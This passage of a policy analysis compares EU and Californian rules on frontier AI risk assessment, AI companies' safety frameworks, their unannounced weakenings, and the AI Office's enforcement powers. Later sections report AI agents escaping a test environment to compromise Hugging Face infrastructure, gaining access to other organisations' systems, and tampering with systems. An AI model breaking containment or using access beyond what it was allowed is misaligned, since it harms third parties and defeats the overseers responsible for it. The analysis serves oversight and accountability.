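How much this matters depends on whether EU assessments protect people elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European authorities, because varying the paperwork by country costs little. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes the worldwide minimum. The second view is more convincing for changes made in training than for safeguards such as filters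 or identity checks, which a provider can switch off by country.

### What large platforms have to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act covers many of the social harms that the American laws omit. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. Designation depends on the number of users, not on compute or capability, and the threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

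Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service, including its algorithms. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
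- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The platform law's list therefore includes discrimination, and nobody has to show that it is specific to advanced models, as they would under the AI Act. This is one reason Hacker and colleagues consider the platform law better than the AI Act at identifying systemic risk. However, the list omits employment and financial stability, and it could cover the environment only through a broad reading of health or fundamental rights.

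A platform must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok's mass production of non-consensual intimate images on X as a nearly perfect example of harm from joining a model to a platform. An image generator inside a social network can create and spread such material in minutes, so the platform should assess the combination before launch, even if the model has not changed. Article 35 then requires the platform to mitigate the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and platforms publish their assessments but can remove confidential information.

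The first published reports, from late 2024, disappointed many readers. A coalition of civil-society groups complained that the reports focused on what users post and included too little about how recommendation systems and other design choices contribute to harm. The reports also contained few figures that outsiders could use to judge whether a safeguard worked.

The law is part of the problem. Hacker and colleagues collect criticism that the Act lists systemic risks without defining the term, which leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. It is unclear whether the "system" to assess is one recommendation algorithm, the platform or everything connected to it. An engineer, a sociologist and a lawyer could each soundly assess the same service and identify different risks, and the regulator would have no principled way to choose among their assessments.

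### When the model is part of a platform

A frontier model embedded in a platform designated under the EU's Digital Services Act is subject to both that act and the EU's AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the model is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding obligations because the platform's risk management already applies to it. The presumption does not hold if significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

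The exception is large, because a platform's assessment of illegal content and public debate gives little information about loss of control or whether its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. The presumption also helps little if a provider sells the same model through a programming interface, since those customers are not using the platform. If the platform and the model belong to different companies, the company with the user data may not be able to retrain the model. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no exemption by itself, so a provider would be unwise to rely on it to skip the Code's assessment.

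Conversely, a chatbot can grow as large as a platform. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for designation. At the end of 2025 the Commission was still examining whether to designate ChatGPT. Designation would require a yearly assessment of ChatGPT's effects on elections, minors and mental wellbeing, none of which OpenAI has to treat as systemic under the Code. But if designation covered only the search function, a long conversation with a lonely user that never triggers a search might fall outside it.

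### What a narrow duty gains and loses

The case for California's approach is that people can tell whether a company has complied. Anyone can see whether a developer published a report on release day, and after an incident, investigators can count the deaths and add up the damage. By contrast, a platform that has to assess "negative effects on civic discourse" can describe its policies at length, and it is hard to prove that this falls short.

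The advantage is smaller before anything has gone wrong, when a risk assessment is supposed to help. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are exact, but the risk of reaching them only has to be "foreseeable and material", and the law doesn't quantify either word. Two developers could estimate the same 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and only one of them could call it material. Outsiders would see only the summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give the state the AI Office's power to test models.

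SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it takes on far less legal risk by promising to "consider appropriate mitigations" than by promising to withhold any model that completes a simulated attack. The Code counters this for the four specified risks by requiring measurable tiers. New York's law requires detail, which may help a little.

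A broad assessment can also be specific. For voting information, a company could commit to testing 5,000 real questions each month before an election, and to fixing the product if more than 1% of the answers could make someone miss a deadline. If it wrote only that it directs users to reliable sources, nobody could falsify the claim. Gardner's test, which found a rate of 5.9%, shows that outsiders could check such a figure. Companies could set similar limits for electricity use or bias in hiring advice. Limits are much harder to set for loneliness or trust in institutions, where researchers still disagree about what to measure.

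A law could therefore list harms as broadly as the Digital Services Act does and require companies to report a number wherever a credible test exists. For harms without such a test, it could require the company to say what measuring them would take and by when it will try. This would cost more than California's reports, and companies would choose flattering measures if regulators let them. But even a weak published figure for a social harm gives outsiders something to dispute, whereas a developer can comply fully with SB 53 and leave the harm out.

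## What providers have done and what the regulator can check

Most of what outsiders know about how AI companies assess risk comes from the safety frameworks the companies publish. These documents describe which dangers a company tests for, which results would make it add safeguards, and when it tests again. Twelve developers have published one, most of them after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Framework that a signatory of the Code gives to the AI Office may differ from the published text, and some companies have more than one document.

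The table lists the latest versions Zhu had collected by September 2026, each with one change that affects what the company assesses or when it has to act.

| Company | Latest public documents | A change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework 2 (24 July 2026) | Since February 2026, a report every three to six months has replaced a trigger based on compute |
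| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Since 2025, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" risk threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) | In 2025, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research lost its example of a twofold acceleration |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (7 April 2026) | For a high-risk model, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" |
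| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) | The company discusses improvements to the framework at least every 12 months, no longer every six |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 June 2026) | General criteria for each risk replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers |

Mistral is not among the twelve developers, but as a signatory it must write a Framework for any systemic-risk model and give the AI Office access to that Framework. A company can therefore be required to do the assessment without appearing in public comparisons.

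### Harms beyond the four specified risks

The published frameworks are policies on catastrophic risk, and most of the harms on the Code's wider list fall outside them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards:

- helping people with basic scientific training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons;
- helping expert teams to make new and far deadlier ones;
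- sabotage by AI systems on which an organisation relies heavily;
- automating research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself.

Anthropic worries about automated research partly because it could rapidly upset the global balance of power. This risk is similar to concentration of power, which is on the Code's wider list. The company addresses other concerns through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts.

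Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, closely follows the Code's mandatory list. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. It added the first tiers for harmful manipulation in March 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces. The framework includes automated research as a tier of loss of control. Anthropic may well consider unemployment or mental health in its confidential Model Reports, but the public tiers cover only the Code's four specified risks.

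The other companies' frameworks are similarly narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies concentrate on predefined categories such as weapons and cyber offence. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

A company could show the wider assessment with little extra work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code. A company that adopted it would review all five types of risk in the Act and publish its reasons for including or excluding each specific risk. Readers could then see that the company had considered a risk such as emotional dependence, and could challenge its reasons if it left that risk out.

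### What makes a company reassess

METR's template also calls for light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) doubles, after every phase of post-training, and before the company gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. A full assessment would follow the Code's rules.

The companies' own rules leave more room for judgement. In its provision on fine-tuned models, OpenAI presumes that further training does not make a fairly safe model dangerous. That may be true of most fine-tuning, but there is evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Zhu also cites a revision concerning safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" became a statement that it may be updated "if deemed necessary".

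Microsoft said it lengthened its review interval to align with "regulatory obligations". Both the Code and California's law require a review only once a year, so Microsoft seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise with the legal minimum.

### Anthropic's move from compute to the calendar

Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The company used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those improvements.

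That second interval had previously been three months. Anthropic explained that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that the delay had improved them. A longer interval would prevent rushed evaluations that fail to show a model's full abilities.

Version 3.0 replaced both triggers in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. If it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model belongs in the report. Anthropic revised its approach to these interim updates in May 2026.

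The company justified the rewrite partly by arguing that overall risk depends on all developers, so a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones to set the pace of development. It also said it could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Earlier that month, it had reported that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

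These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted fewer fixed rules, but not specifically why it dropped the compute trigger. Zhu found that Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

The difference matters most when progress is fast. Suppose effective compute quadruples two months after a report. The old rule required a comprehensive assessment then. Under the new one, the next report may be four months away, and Anthropic has to act sooner only if it judges the model "significantly more capable". The fixed schedule works better when progress is slow, because a report falls due even if no single model has improved much. For models on the EU market, Anthropic must also follow the Code's schedule, so the change in its voluntary policy does not relax its duties there.

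Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what a regular public reassessment can reveal. It has sections on what has changed in the policy since the previous report and on how the policy treats unreleased models. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents with its own models. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a disclosure that, for 11 months, filters against help with biological weapons had not covered the company's 133 million exchanges with contractors, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. The public would not have learned of either correction if the report had gone only to a regulator.

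### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best combined score was 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The best combined score for risk analysis and evaluation was only 39%, perhaps because methods for frontier AI are still immature. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds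 used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

The scores measure what companies have written down rather than what they do, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, and one that promised a great deal and did little would score well. Three of the study's authors also helped write the risk-management proposal behind the criteria, so the study applies its authors' own idea of good practice. The low scores are good evidence that companies have made few commitments outsiders can hold them to, but weak evidence that the companies are careless.

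They are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all issued new versions since the study appeared in December 2025. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score again after each revision, because a company is no longer bound by a text it has replaced.

### Changes that companies do not announce

Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, how strongly it bound the company, or what followed from a test result.

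For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of the revision would learn of it. On the strict measure, a change was silent unless the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. On the lenient measure, it was enough if the company had named the kind of commitment involved. xAI had published no explanations at all, which left eight pairs with 392 material changes:

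| Measure | Silent changes | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 252 | 64% | 59 to 69% |
| Lenient | 118 | 30% | 26 to 35% |

The remaining third were changes that a company had described only in general terms. The end of Anthropic's compute trigger is one of them.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. When these are counted, the share falls to just under half of all material changes, though a new commitment may not make up for a weakened one.

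On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were thus vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings, but hardly more likely to leave them out of the changelog altogether. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write a changelog may simply describe the new features they care about.

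A Claude model did the first pass of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Three more runs of the same model led Zhu to re-examine 249 disputed rows. This cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but changed the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more dependable. The strict rate still depends on how finely one divides a document, and is 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment.

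No other person coded the documents independently, and every model involved came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was too low, by the usual standard, to support even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or vague. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so others can check them.

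The most reliable form of explanation was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes counted as silent under the strict measure. Even with a redline, readers must work out for themselves which edits matter. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. The Code calls for a changelog explaining how and why a Framework changed, and California calls for a justification, but a company can satisfy either with a general description. The AI Office receives each new version, so it could compile the list Zhu proposes itself.

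### What the AI Office can demand, test and order

The AI Office can now obtain information that companies choose not to publish. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model under Article 92 if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. Article 93 lets it issue orders to providers, up to the recall of a model.

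The Office could use these powers to check whether a provider had repeated an assessment. It could request the dates of all model versions and assessments, look for a version with new abilities but no new assessment, and test that version.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a founder of a firm that represents model providers before the EU authorities. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful because an employee may know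 that a company skipped an assessment even if no document records it.

In the last days before enforcement, OpenAI described how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to other organisations' systems. The Office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies to be insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the requests Virkkunen confirmed were those sent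 in August or a later round. By early December, the Commission had announced no fine or order in either case.

### The incident report over Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing open models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office, and lawyers have since disagreed about whether it was required to do so.

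In a blog post titled *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compliance trainer Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute how far the Act covers such incidents.

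The Act can be read either way on whether a break-in at a software platform is a serious incident. A serious incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in fits none of these neatly, although harm to property comes closest. The Code is clearer, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had good reason to report. A company that has not signed could more easily argue that it did not have to.

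Within weeks, the same uncertainty arose over a second incident, known as RubyGems. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies in practice decide how, when and what to report.

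Filing a report does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will establish what went wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules require no independent investigation, and that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. The public has learned of recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, not through the mandatory reporting systems.

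An incident can also be grounds for a new risk assessment under the Code. OpenAI may have updated its Model Report after July or concluded that its earlier reasoning still held. Neither Hugging Face nor the public can find out from the published record, because the Model Report is confidential.

### Can outsiders tell that a reassessment took place?

Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A summary of a Model Report describes the results and safeguards in general terms, but does not have to include which change prompted the assessment.

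| Event | What the AI Office receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a new systemic-risk model | The full Model Report | The release, and a summary where the Code requires one |
| It changes the model and repeats the assessment | The updated report | Possibly an updated summary |
| It decides that a change is immaterial | Nothing, unless the Office asks | Nothing |
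| It revises its Framework | The new version and changelog | A published version or summary, often with an incomplete list of changes |
| Its model causes a serious incident | An incident report | Whatever the company or the victim discloses |

Outsiders can reliably observe a reassessment only when a company chooses to publish it, as Anthropic did in August. If a company gives its chatbot a new tool in March and publishes nothing about risk, outsiders cannot tell whether it did a full assessment, judged the tool immaterial, or forgot to check.

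Companies have good reasons to keep much of a Model Report confidential. A full account of how a model failed its safety tests could show attackers which weaknesses to exploit. Reports may also contain trade secrets, personal data or information that export controls or national security rules protect. Anthropic gives these reasons for redacting its own Risk Reports. Staff may also write more frankly for a regulator than for competitors and journalists, which can make a confidential report more useful to the AI Office than a public one.

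None of these reasons justifies hiding that an assessment happened. A company could publish the date of each full assessment, the model version, the kind of change that prompted the assessment, and whether any risk rating rose or fell. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this information. Researchers could compare the dates with the company's releases and ask about any gaps.

Outside reviewers can check some of the information that has to stay secret. Under Anthropic's policy, they receive a Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions. They comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must not have a financial interest in the company. But a review is compulsory only if the report covers models that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version also omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.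 Anthropic's leadership and governing bodies decide whether both conditions apply. Since April 2026, one of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been able to request a review, and reviewers need its approval.

Providers can easily withdraw other forms of outside access. Zhu found that OpenAI had dropped a commitment to enable external research and government access to its models without mentioning this in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained. Martino Lena (2026) recalls in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently.

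Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which safety work requires a judgement, and that companies record their decision at each one. Her examples include OpenAI's choice to count a model's refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. This avoids mistaking an unwilling model for an incapable one, but it reflects a preference about which error to risk. If the list included the decision not to repeat an assessment, companies' records would fill the emptiest row of the table above. The scheme would not tell companies what to decide, so a bad decision could still be compliant, but others could see it and object.

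Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. An embedded team could see a new version before release and hear why the company considered a change immaterial. The regulator could not fully reconstruct this from documents requested later. The team would need enough technical staff to keep up with frequent releases, and rules to prevent it from becoming too close to the company.

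Internal checks also matter, because employees see these decisions first. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a detailed checklist for doing this. If the people who provide assurance are independent of those who want to release the model, they can insist on a new assessment before the AI Office knows one is due.
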